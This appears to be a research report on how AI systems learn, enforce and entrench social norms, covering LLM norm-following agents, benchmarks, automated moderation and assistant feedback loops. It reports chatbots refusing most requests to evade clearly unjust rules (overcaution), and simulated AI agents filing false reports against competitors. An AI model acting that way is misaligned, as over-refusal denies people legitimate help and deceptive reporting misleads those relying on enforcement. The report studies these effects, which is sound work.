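Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn norms as part of learning to predict text. Leibo and colleagues base a theory of human behaviour on this ability, and the theory also describes how an agent based on a language model could work. The agent predicts what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation, then acts accordingly.

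Suppose a model plays a person called Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. The system retrieves relevant memories, such as Alice's hunger and her liking for apples, and adds them to the text. The model then probably continues the text with Alice eating the apple. If the memories include a friend's request to save the apple, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has a similar effect, but the system would also retrieve it in many other situations.

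The system also receives penalties as text. If Alice remembers hearing that people condemned someone for an act, the same act becomes a less likely continuation for her, even if she has never met the person. The system holds some norms in its memories and others in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a separate list with probabilities attached. In Leibo and colleagues' 2024 account, if someone replaced "hello" with "duck duck duck" in every memory of people saying it, the agent would greet people that way.

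Their two conjectures follow from this reliance on precedent:

- **Norm stability.** Populations with established norms will tend to keep them. Each penalty discourages violations, and it also serves as another example of penalising, so that further penalties become more likely.
- **Norm adoption.** Newcomers will adopt the existing norms. They see others being penalised, begin to comply, and eventually have enough examples to penalise people themselves. This assumes that newcomers recognise what counts as a penalty and complete patterns much as the locals do.

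Leibo and colleagues support these predictions with informal reasoning, not theorems or experimental results. Neither prediction depends on whether the norm is good. Many people have to act together to change a convention, because one dissenter adds only one precedent to many old ones. Argument may not help much either, because in their 2026 account, repetition changes the norms stored in a model's weights, and good arguments have no advantage over bad ones.

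Predicting the likely continuation of a text does not separate useful norms from harmful ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that "appropriate" does not always mean "morally good", and point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. The training text may also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that systems that learn norms from children's stories may learn ideas about parenting that people have since dropped, even if the stories are only ten years old.

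Text has an advantage over records of zaps or movements because it can include people's complaints. The night-message team's chat history may include a remark like "I wish we could all stop doing this", which is evidence about the endorsed norm. But a model predicting what a team member does when a message arrives at eleven will probably still predict that the member answers. The complaint would affect the model's output more if somebody asked it which rules the team would like to drop.

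### Why a pointless rule can help a group

Many of the rules a machine will encounter do nothing useful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if nobody else gains or loses anything material when a person follows it. A dress code is silly in this sense, even if it means a lot to the people who follow it, while a speed limit is an important rule because it makes other people safer.

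One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers. If a robot learned only the steps that make arrows fly well, its arrows would break the group's rules.

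Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members to find out what such rules might be good for. In each encounter, an outsider who may break a rule meets two members, a potential victim and a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is the type who punishes violations. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys it and loses 1 if not, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they see and leave if membership no longer seems worthwhile.

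Silly rules create encounters in addition to those over important rules. Nothing is at stake in these extra encounters, but each one shows whether another member of the community punishes people who break rules.

In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but no one was sure of this. Silly rules helped when punishers could easily signal their readiness to punish. When nine in ten encounters concerned silly rules, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more of their members. In another test, only 40% of members were punishers, so people were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules then broke up sooner because their members found this out faster.

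*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports that a taboo on something harmless can help agents learn to follow a useful taboo. The agents learned by trial and error as they foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They avoided the berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those that ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the agents' overall rewards further because it gave them more practice at enforcement. Agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish, so this practice also helped protect them from the poison.

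In both simulations, the benefit comes from more occasions for enforcement, which harmless rules can supply, so neither result shows that harmful rules help. A harmful rule would add a loss every time somebody obeyed it. Even silly rules became a burden when signals reduced payoffs too much. When members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, and each signal reduced payoffs by 0.02, a fiftieth of what was at stake in an important encounter, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

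The quick break-ups in the 2018 model also aren't evidence that people can easily escape a harmful norm. Members left because too few people enforced the useful rules, and no rule in the model harmed those who followed it. Reliable punishment was a reason to stay in the model, but on the night-message team it keeps the bad rule going.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI system should learn to tell silly rules from important ones. Otherwise it may assume that every rule it sees enforced matters equally to people, and when it can't fully satisfy both a safety rule and a dress rule, it may compromise on safety as readily as on dress. They also ask, but don't answer, whether the meaning of silly rules would change once robots learned and enforced them.

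### How well current models learn an unfamiliar rule

Tests that use familiar manners can't show whether a model learned a norm from a community or during training. *NormGym*, a benchmark by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), avoids this problem by using 50 arbitrary rules. A rule might close off one door, require a certain rhythm of moving and waiting, or make people queue in a zigzag.

The model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, alongside five to nine other agents who are subject to the same hidden rule. It can see everyone's actions, and a red cross marks anybody who has just broken the rule. Over 200 steps, the model runs its own errands and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the rule is. It then has to complete new errands using its final statement. It succeeds only if it finishes both parts of its task without breaking the rule.

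| Who controlled the newcomer | Success rate in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Human participants, best result for each rule | 88.0% |

Most of the difficulty is in discovering the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the experimenters told it the rule. The human figure shows that people can solve the task, but it overstates the average person's ability because it takes the best performance on each of 25 rules. Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well in unfamiliar layouts, at 51.3%, so it had learned more than a safe route through one room.

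The stronger models improved their statements quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though they kept breaking rules and receiving penalties. They learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and almost nothing from watching others comply. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

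Li and colleagues also tested whether models mistake a common habit for a rule. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that was unrelated to the rule and that nobody enforced. In this small test, the model never named the habit as the rule, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes inferred rules that didn't exist. In one run, it inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its false rule for 56 steps and changed it only after receiving a penalty itself.

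*NormGym* measures how well a model adopts whatever rules its community enforces. A high score is good if those rules are sound, but a model with a perfect score would adopt the night-message rule as readily as any other. The benchmark also keeps each rule fixed, so it can't measure how quickly a model would detect that a community had dropped one.

A false prohibition is especially hard to unlearn for a model that learns mainly from its own penalties. Because the model avoids the act, it never tests whether the act is penalised, and it learns little from seeing others do it freely. If the model also moderated a forum, it could start to penalise people under a rule that the community never had.

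## How automated enforcement raises the cost of breaking a norm

People let most breaches of everyday norms pass. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), Désilets, Brisson and colleagues described small breaches, such as swearing at a children's daycare, to 314 people in Quebec and asked how they would react. Participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time. They would have criticised the person to somebody else in 12% of cases, avoided the person in 5%, and said something to the person directly in only 10%.

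These are stated intentions, and nearly all the participants were women. Habits also differ between countries. In a survey of 57 countries that Désilets and colleagues cite, people in 26 thought verbal confrontation was the more appropriate response. But if witnesses react to only 27% of breaches, a machine that reacts to all of them could impose a penalty about a quarter as severe and still produce the same average penalty per breach.

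### What changes when a machine takes over

Suppose the night-message team's employer installs software that scores response times. The software differs from disapproving colleagues in several ways:

| | Colleagues | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody has to notice the missing reply | It logs every reply |
| Speed | A remark the next day, or a grudge that surfaces months later | A flag within minutes |
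| Consistency | Depends on who is slow and who is watching | The same cut-off for everyone |
| Cost to the enforcer | Awkwardness and possible retaliation | Almost nothing per case |
| Discretion | They can overlook a late reply from someone with a sick child | Only the exceptions that somebody programmed |
| Appeal | A word with whoever complained | Often unclear whom to ask |

The burden of enforcing a norm limits how much people punish one another, and software removes that limit. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) makes a similar point about the police, who set priorities partly because they don't have the staff to pursue everything. Once a machine reports every minor offence, officials find it harder to ignore any of them.

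Discretion and appeal affect who is penalised. Custers gives the example of a man caught speeding by a camera while his wife is in labour beside him. The camera records the offence regardless of the circumstances, though a court can cancel the fine. When a platform's design enforces the rule, people may not know who set it.

Automated detection makes breaking a norm riskier only if a penalty follows. Custers notes that licence-plate readers produce so many alerts that officers frequently turn them off.

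### Adding a machine to the model

In the model of leaving a norm, *g* is a person's gain from leaving and *h*(1 − *x*) is the human sanction, which shrinks as the share who have left, *x*, grows. Now add a machine that imposes a sanction *m* on everyone who breaks the norm, however many people do so. A person leaves once

*g* > *h*(1 − *x*) + *m*, which is the same as *x* > 1 − (*g* − *m*)/*h*.

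With *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, the tipping point is one third without a machine sanction. A machine sanction of 1 doubles it to two thirds. At 2 there is no tipping point, because the machine sanction alone cancels the gain from leaving the norm. Above 2, people would go back to obeying the norm even if everybody had left it and nobody disapproved of breaking it.

Other machines track current practice, so their sanction weakens as the norm does. If the sanction weakens at the same rate as human disapproval, it equals *m*(1 − *x*), and people abandon the norm once *g* > (*h* + *m*)(1 − *x*).

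| Machine sanction *m* | Tipping point if the sanction is fixed | Tipping point if it tracks practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | None | 3/5 |
| 3 | None | 2/3 |

A tracking machine with a sanction of 3 therefore protects the norm no better than a fixed one with a sanction of 1. Even a tracking sanction of 10 leaves a tipping point, at about 85%. Stricter sanctions make a norm harder to leave, but leaving can become impossible if the sanction stays fixed as the community changes.

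On the night-message team, where *g* is 3 and *h* is 5, software with a fixed sanction of 1 raises the number who must stop first from four to six. With a fixed sanction of 3, nobody can ever gain by stopping. Whether the sanction is fixed can depend on a small design choice. If the software flags every reply that takes longer than 15 minutes, it will keep doing so after the whole team has changed its habits. If it flags people who are much slower than the team's current average, the flags will become rarer as the team slows down. A classifier that its developers have stopped training, like the one in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry field, applies a fixed sanction.

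These results depend on two assumptions. One is that the machine's sanction adds to human disapproval. If colleagues leave enforcement entirely to the software, *h* falls to zero, and a weak fixed sanction of 1 would no longer deter anyone who gains 2 by abandoning the norm, so automation could accidentally weaken it. Désilets and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect the opposite. After participants saw how 22 other people reacted to breaches, mostly with some form of punishment, they chose to punish more often themselves, although on the whole they judged the breaches no more harshly than before. But they had seen humans react, and nobody has shown that watching a machine punish has the same effect.

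The other assumption is that people who have stopped following the norm don't press others to stop. If they press as hard as those who still follow it, the condition becomes *g* > *h*(1 − 2*x*) + *m*. A fixed sanction of 2 then gives a tipping point of one half, and leaving becomes impossible only when *m* reaches 5. Organised dissent can therefore overturn a norm even when automated sanctions would stop the same people from doing so separately.

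Automated enforcement also protects good norms, by the same arithmetic. Suppose each dog owner saves 2 points of effort by not cleaning up, but loses 5 when everybody's dogs foul the park. If disapproval alone sustains the norm, again with *h* = 3, the norm collapses once a third of owners stop cleaning up, and everyone ends up 3 points worse off. A fixed machine sanction of 2 prevents the collapse.

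### Evidence from Facebook and Reddit

The model assumes that people respond to automated penalties. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, tested this on 412 million comments by American adults on Facebook. A classifier scored how likely each comment was to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone using the default settings. If it passed a higher one, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the author.

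A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is much like one that scores just below it, so any sharp difference in what happens afterwards is probably an effect of deletion. For authors with no recent violations, and for threads with at most 20 comments before the deletion, the effects were large:

| What Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted | Average just below the threshold | Change due to deletion |
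|---|---|---|
| Author's comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| All comments and posts by the author in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later comments in the thread that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| All later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

After four weeks, commenters were still breaking the rule less, but the estimated fall in their overall posting had shrunk to about two comments and was no longer statistically reliable. Deleting comments had no reliable effect in longer threads, and hiding them had no reliable effect in any setting, though it might have at a different threshold.

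In short threads, other participants also broke the rule less. They didn't see the deleted comment, so they had nothing to answer or imitate. Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, since Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. Deletion may have changed what Bicchieri calls their empirical expectations, meaning their beliefs about what others do. For a harmful norm, this would be a second obstacle to change, because people who are ready to abandon the norm cannot see that others have already begun to.

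An author who learned to phrase threats in ways that Facebook's systems missed would look the same in the study as one who had stopped making them. The results show that automated sanctions work, but not that they have entrenched anything harmful, since few people would want the rule against inciting violence to disappear.

Stating a rule can change behaviour even without additional punishment. In 2016, Reddit's science forum had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who had recently been removing roughly half of newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports an experiment on 2,190 of the forum's discussions. Some opened with a notice, and the moderators couldn't see which ones did. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice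 listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators.

Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. As a rough illustration, 100 newcomer comments with 48 removals would become 170 with about 66 removals. The forum gained many more acceptable comments, but its moderators may have had more to remove. Matias could not tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment.

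So clear rules don't necessarily drive people away. But this kind of notice would presumably also work for a bad rule, and newcomers would take it as a sign that the rule has support, whatever members privately think.

### Refusing to help people break rules

A chatbot can make a rule harder to break without punishing anybody, by refusing to help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how chatbots treat rules that don't deserve compliance. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests from people who wanted to get around a rule. Some of the rules were sound. In the other cases there was an obvious reason to break the rule; for example, a housing policy discriminated against families, or an employer had changed a workplace rule retroactively.

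Across 18 configurations of models from early 2026, the chatbots declined 75.4% of requests in which the rule no longer warranted compliance. Excluding requests that called for risky knowledge, such as how to get past a security system, they still declined 59.6%. In more than half of the refusals, they discussed what was wrong with the rule before declining. Grok 4 was the most permissive, helping in 58% of cases, but it was no better than the others at telling good rules from bad and helped people evade sound rules a third of the time.

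The figures somewhat overstate how unhelpful the chatbots were, because every request was for help evading a rule, and an answer that only directed the user to a lawyer or a complaints procedure counted as a refusal. A chatbot also has only the user's account, and people who want to break a rule don't always describe it fairly. Some caution is reasonable for that reason, although Pattison and colleagues chose cases in which the injustice was clear from the request.

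They also worry that people who ask chatbots for advice in private will stop adding to the public forums where anyone could find workarounds for bad rules. In the model, a chatbot's refusal works like a small fixed *m*, because it doesn't depend on how many others have already abandoned the rule. Private conversations also make *x* harder to see.

### The argument over perfect enforcement

Legal scholars have debated for years whether a society should want to catch every offence. In Chapter 5 of *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, Zittrain (2008) discussed "perfect enforcement" in relation to devices that their makers still control after sale. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents could make perfect enforcement possible for the first time by detecting and penalising even the most trivial offences.

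One objection is that perfect enforcement prevents civil disobedience. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) distinguishes between telling people by law that they "shouldn't" do something and using technology to make sure they "can't". A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) illustrates the difference with Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay a tax in protest. He could not have refused if the state had deducted the tax from his pay.

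A second objection, which Custers develops at length, is that breaches provide information about a rule. If many people break it and officials no longer think it worth punishing them, the rule may be out of date. Many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy in the 1970s and 1980s, and several later repealed their laws against it. Schneier, in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, quotes an essay that makes the same argument about same-sex marriage. According to the essay, Minnesota probably would not have legalised same-sex marriage if everyone had obeyed the state's sodomy laws, which effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If a machine had enforced such laws perfectly, few voters would have known an openly gay couple.

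Perfect enforcement could also obstruct reform through the courts. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that people who want to challenge a law might be penalized before a court could hear them. *Lecture I* (2024), on governance by algorithm, warns of the illusion that we can settle on the right norms, build a system to implement them and then forget about governing. American constitutional law may offer little protection against perfect enforcement. According to Fallon's *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches don't restrict government technology that detects only illegal conduct.

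These arguments are about laws, but they apply more strongly to social norms. A legislature can repeal a law that everybody still obeys, but a social norm ends only when people stop following it, so someone has to break it first.

Most people who break rules, however, are not reformers. *Position* (2026) argues that most lawbreaking, such as fraud, theft and bribery, is self-interested and comes at others' expense. Custers concedes that deviations from the rules are usually not beneficial, and compares them to mutations, most of which don't help an organism survive. Leaving room for disobedience therefore harms the victims of ordinary offences. How much room is worthwhile depends on the rule. Letting people ignore a dress code can teach a society much more than letting more people drive drunk, which would teach it little.

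Human discretion can also be arbitrary or biased. Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, describes a Chicago study that compared the drivers on each road with those penalised there. On roads where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of camera tickets but about 70% of police stops. On roads where half of the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for about half of camera tickets but less than 20% of police stops.

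The comparison is imperfect. Police reports recorded each driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers had to estimate it from the neighbourhood to which the city mailed the ticket, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. Police also stop people for things that a speed camera doesn't check, such as expired registration. A camera that treats every passing car alike can still be part of an unfair system. Sutton and Tilahun warn in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* that camera placement, the number of tickets and the structure of fines may reinforce racial and economic inequality.

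Even so, the Chicago figures weaken the case for relying on lax enforcement to keep change possible. Officers may overlook many offences but not those committed by the people with the best reasons to object to a rule. If leniency goes mainly to people the enforcers already favour, everyone else faces nearly perfect enforcement anyway. *Lecture I* suggests a better standard, under which those who exercise discretion should have proper authority, be trustworthy and answer individually for abusing it. A police force doesn't meet any of these conditions just because it is too overworked to catch most offences.

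### Evasion, exit and backlash

The model leaves out some of the ways people can respond to an automated enforcer, such as evading it. Rich expects a few determined offenders to defeat almost any technical barrier, by which time the police may have turned their attention elsewhere. Such evasion rarely changes a norm, because those who manage it have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Others leave the community, which helps them personally but can make the norm harder to change for those who stay. Suppose a norm tips once a third of members abandon it, and 30 members of a 100-member forum have done so. Four more would be enough to tip it. If 20 of the 30 quit the forum, only 10 dissenters remain among 80 members, and it would take 17 more. The Facebook study found little sign of lasting withdrawal, but it covered penalties for violent comments on a very large platform. Members of a small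 forum with similar alternatives might leave more readily.

People may also turn against the machine itself. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented driving without a fastened seatbelt. According to Rich, public outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement. Custers describes a similar reaction in Iowa, where supporters of a ban on traffic cameras argued that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. Backlash can thus bring *m* back to zero, but like the machine, it doesn't distinguish useful rules, such as wearing a seatbelt, from harmful ones. Drivers could also complain to a legislature, while employees and forum members usually have no equivalent.

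Finally, people or programs can exploit an enforcer that relies on reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of competing AI agents that could report rule-breakers. Agents that broke the rules filed false reports against their competitors, sometimes without being told to. When a report alone was enough to remove an agent, well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as badly behaved ones in two of the three simulated settings. Checking reports and tracking each reporter's reliability made enforcement considerably more accurate.

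On the team that answers messages at night, a manager who benefits from the late replies could use false reports against the first person to stop replying. Checking the reports would protect that person from false accusations, but not from an accurate report that they had stopped replying at night.

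## How feedback between a model and its users slows change

An automated enforcer that learns from a community also changes the behaviour it learns from. On the night-message team, the email assistant answers promptly at eleven at night while its owner sleeps. This encourages colleagues to keep answering promptly at night too, and all of these replies enter the team's logs. When a developer retrains the assistant on the logs, the rule that night messages get prompt answers looks at least as strong as before, although some of the evidence came from the assistant.

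This loop can keep the rule in place even if nobody in it favours the rule. More data of the same kind won't correct the assistant, because it never sends a late reply, and only a late reply could show whether colleagues still mind them.

### The evidence that enforcement removes

Suppose a forum bans posts about salaries because 80% of its members object to them, and installs a filter that removes every one. Five years later, only 20% of members would object. The forum's records can't show this change, because no member has seen a salary post since the filter started, let alone reacted to one. (The numbers are invented.)

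Retraining on recent data can make the problem worse. If the developers label each removed post as a violation, 1,000 removals add 1,000 examples of the rule to the new filter's training data, and none of them reflects a member's opinion.

Human moderators leave a similar gap in the records, but they miss more posts than a filter does. If they catch 90% of salary posts, members still see 100 out of every 1,000, compared with one if a filter catches 99.9%. With 100 posts getting through, the moderators may notice that hardly anybody complains any more.

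Users also give more feedback when a filter is too lenient than when it is too strict. Members see the offending posts that a lenient filter misses and complain, but usually only the people whose posts were removed know that a filter is too strict, and moderators have some reason to discount what they say.

Recommender systems have a related problem. Tomašev and colleagues cite 2018 research in which a system's recommendations contaminated its later training data. As a result, users' behaviour became more alike and the system served them less well.

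### How far behind an assistant can keep people

Missing data explains why a system may fail to notice that people have changed. Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants adds that the system may also slow the change itself. It describes each person and assistant with six quantities:

- *V*, the values the user holds now.
- *M*, the assistant's record of those values.
- *E*, the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in current conditions.
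- *α*, the strength with which the assistant pulls the user towards its record.
- *λ*, the rate at which the assistant updates its record.
- *w*, the rate at which the user learns from experience.

At each step, the user moves partly towards the assistant's record and partly towards the environment, while the record moves towards the user:

change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

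The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends, but when everybody faces the same environment, friends don't affect the population's average path.

Now let the environment drift at a constant speed *v*. After a while, the user and the record both move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. That is enough to work out the distances:

1. The record moves at speed *v* only if *λ*(*V* − *M*) = *v*. It therefore trails the user by *v*/*λ*.
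2. The user moves at speed *v* only if *w*(*E* − *V*) − *α*(*V* − *M*) = *v*. Putting in the first result gives *w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + *αv*/*λ*.
3. Dividing by *w* gives *E* − *V* = *v* × (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*).

A distance divided by a speed is a time, so the user is (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) steps out of date. With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings of *α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the user would still be 20 steps behind, because people take time to learn. A step has no fixed length and the settings are not measurements, so the doubling only illustrates how the model works.

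| Assistant's pull *α* | Update rate *λ* | Steps the user is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 |

The delay depends on the ratio of *α* to *λ*. A very persuasive assistant with an up-to-date record does no more damage than a mildly persuasive one with an older record, and a weak pull towards a very old record is the worst case in the table. (Tomašev and colleagues also propose assistants that reduce their pull when users fall behind.)

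Users may not notice the delay. In the model, people decide whether to rely on an assistant by how well its record matches their own values. At the default settings, the record is only 10 steps behind the user, however strong the pull, so the assistant seems to reflect its user's values well even though the record is 50 steps behind the environment.

### Double stagnation

So far this report has assumed that the environment changes independently of what people think. But laws, workplace policies and schools partly follow public opinion, so people who are slow to change can slow their institutions too. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

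To model it, they let outside forces push the environment at speed *v*, while institutions pull it back towards the population's average values at a rate *κ*. If the environment's resulting speed is *u*, then

*u* = *v* − *κ*(*E* − *V*).

The previous derivation still holds with *u* in place of *v*, so *E* − *V* equals *u*(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*. Substituting this gives

*u* = *v* / [1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)].

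If institutions respond to people as fast as people respond to the environment, *κ* = *w*. If *α* = *λ* as well, the denominator is 1 + 2, and society changes at one third of the pace that outside forces alone would produce. Without the assistant's pull, the denominator is 1 + 1, and the proportion rises to one half.

This slowdown could easily be missed in a survey, because people would seem better adapted to their institutions. At the default settings, the gap between people and their environment is 40*v* when the environment moves independently. With responsive institutions it is 40 × *v*/3, or about 13*v*, because the institutions have slowed down as well.

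### A delay or a trap

The model treats the moving environment as the right target, and its formula gives the same 40 steps whether society changes for better or worse. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a serious limitation, since a society can also drift towards weaker protection of human rights, and an assistant that holds people to their earlier values would then protect those rights.

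The model also leaves out what makes harmful norms stable. In the model, each person benefits from any small move towards the environment, whatever the others do, but on the night-message team, a person who moves alone towards quiet evenings loses 2 points. The model has no such penalty and no tipping point, so it cannot contain that kind of bad equilibrium. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for any positive settings, the effects of a sudden shock eventually die away.

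Their description of the simulations sometimes suggests that change stops altogether. For example, they say that a population with a strong pull, *α* = 0.5, "gets trapped" after a sudden change in the environment. But that simulation stopped 120 steps after the change. If the other settings were at their defaults, the equations imply that the population was still adapting at that point, with about 37% of the gap left. Closing 90% of the original gap would take roughly 290 steps, compared with about 46 without the pull.

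It is also uncertain whether real assistants pull people towards their own past. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite show that AI can influence people, but not that it influences them in this direction. In one, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced people's entrenched belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

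In some variants of the model, the user comes closer to being trapped. If the developers stop updating the record (*λ* is zero), then after a single change in the environment the user moves only a third of the way towards the new environment and stays there. The developers may also build in fixed values of their own. If these attract the record as strongly as the user does, the user ends up halfway between the developers' values and the environment.

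An assistant can also control what its user learns about the world. If half of what the user learns reflects the assistant's record, the delay rises from 40 steps to 90. If nine tenths does, the delay is 490 steps, and a user who learns only from the assistant's record never catches up. This variant may matter most for social norms, because people learn norms largely by seeing what others do.

An ordinary delay can defeat reform if the norm has a tipping point. In the earlier example, leaving a norm is worth 2, a lone leaver faces human disapproval of 3, and a machine that tracks current practice adds a sanction of up to 2. That norm tips once 60% have left. If 70% leave together on the same day, human disapproval falls to 0.9, but the machine's record still shows that everyone complies, so the machine imposes the full 2. Leavers now face a total penalty of 2.9 for a benefit of 2. If each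 update closes a tenth of the gap between the record and actual practice, leaving remains a net loss until the tenth update. Leavers might hold out that long if updates are weekly, but if they are monthly, many would probably give up, and the record would then show that the norm had survived.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a trap that can form without any pull towards the past. Handing work to an AI can be sensible for each person, but without communication or institutional safeguards it can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves the group worse off. In this case, shared standards of evidence suffer. The argument is theoretical and concerns how people use AI more than how AI learns norms, but unlike the drift model, it has a bad equilibrium that people can't escape by acting individually.

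### Mistaking an echo for agreement

People who consult the same model may also hear their own opinions repeated back to them and mistake this for independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could make a whole population confident of something false.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and a language model estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of colleagues who would mind a late reply. Each person keeps collecting private evidence and reports an overall opinion to the language model, which combines the reports and sends everyone the result. People treat the result as new information, although it already includes their own reports.

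Let *a* be the weight the language model gives each person's opinion, and *b* the weight each person gives the model's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, an opinion the model expresses comes back from all 100, so after one round trip it has 100 × *a* × *b* times its original weight.

When the product is below 1, old opinions fade and new evidence brings everyone to the truth. When it is above 1, old opinions multiply faster than evidence accumulates, and the group never settles on the truth. In a group of 100, the product goes above 1 if *a* and *b* both exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the product at 0.9 and 15 with it at 1.1. The runs at 0.9 moved towards the right answer, and every run at 1.1 settled on a wrong one.

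The low threshold is less alarming than it looks. People would give the model less weight if they realised it was repeating their own views, and Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow. People also check facts, and models learn from sources other than their users.

In this way, people can measure what colleagues expect of one another, but not whether a norm is good. A loop like this could therefore sustain pluralistic ignorance. If everyone reads in the model's output that most colleagues mind late replies, each person may report that belief back to the model, even if few colleagues actually mind.

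Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, to run 100 agents, and gave the agents opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an expert who summarised the agents' opinions and broadcast the summary. On each of four topics, the agents' opinions ended up close together, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average had started near the middle.

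The set-up made convergence likely because the experimenters assigned each agent a level of trust in the expert, ran every agent on the same model, and introduced no new evidence about the topic during the simulation.

In their third test, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of GPT. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study.

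| Test on the main measure | Change in variety |
|---|---|
| Trend over the whole period, GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Trend over the whole period, GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version switches | Turned downwards |
| Effect of version switches on the most active 1% of users | Fell, but not statistically reliable |

Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis of the most active users with five other measures. All the estimates were negative, but only two were statistically reliable. They call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety dropped. One possibility is that a new version's different abilities changed what people asked it.

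To test whether feedback entrenches norms, researchers would have to measure how long people take to abandon a norm with and without the feedback. Even strong evidence that variety had dropped would not show that norms had become harder to change, because people can converge quickly on a new norm, and a community can keep an old one for decades while arguing about it.

### When agents learn from one another

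Feedback can also run between AI systems. In one variant of Tomašev and colleagues' model, two users never meet and their circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1, but their assistants learn from each other. If each assistant learns from the other as fast as from its own user, the users settle permanently at about +0.43 and −0.43 at the default settings, more than halfway to the middle.

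Experiments with language-model agents show how a group can arrive at a convention that none of its members preferred at first. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of the same model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five pairings but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

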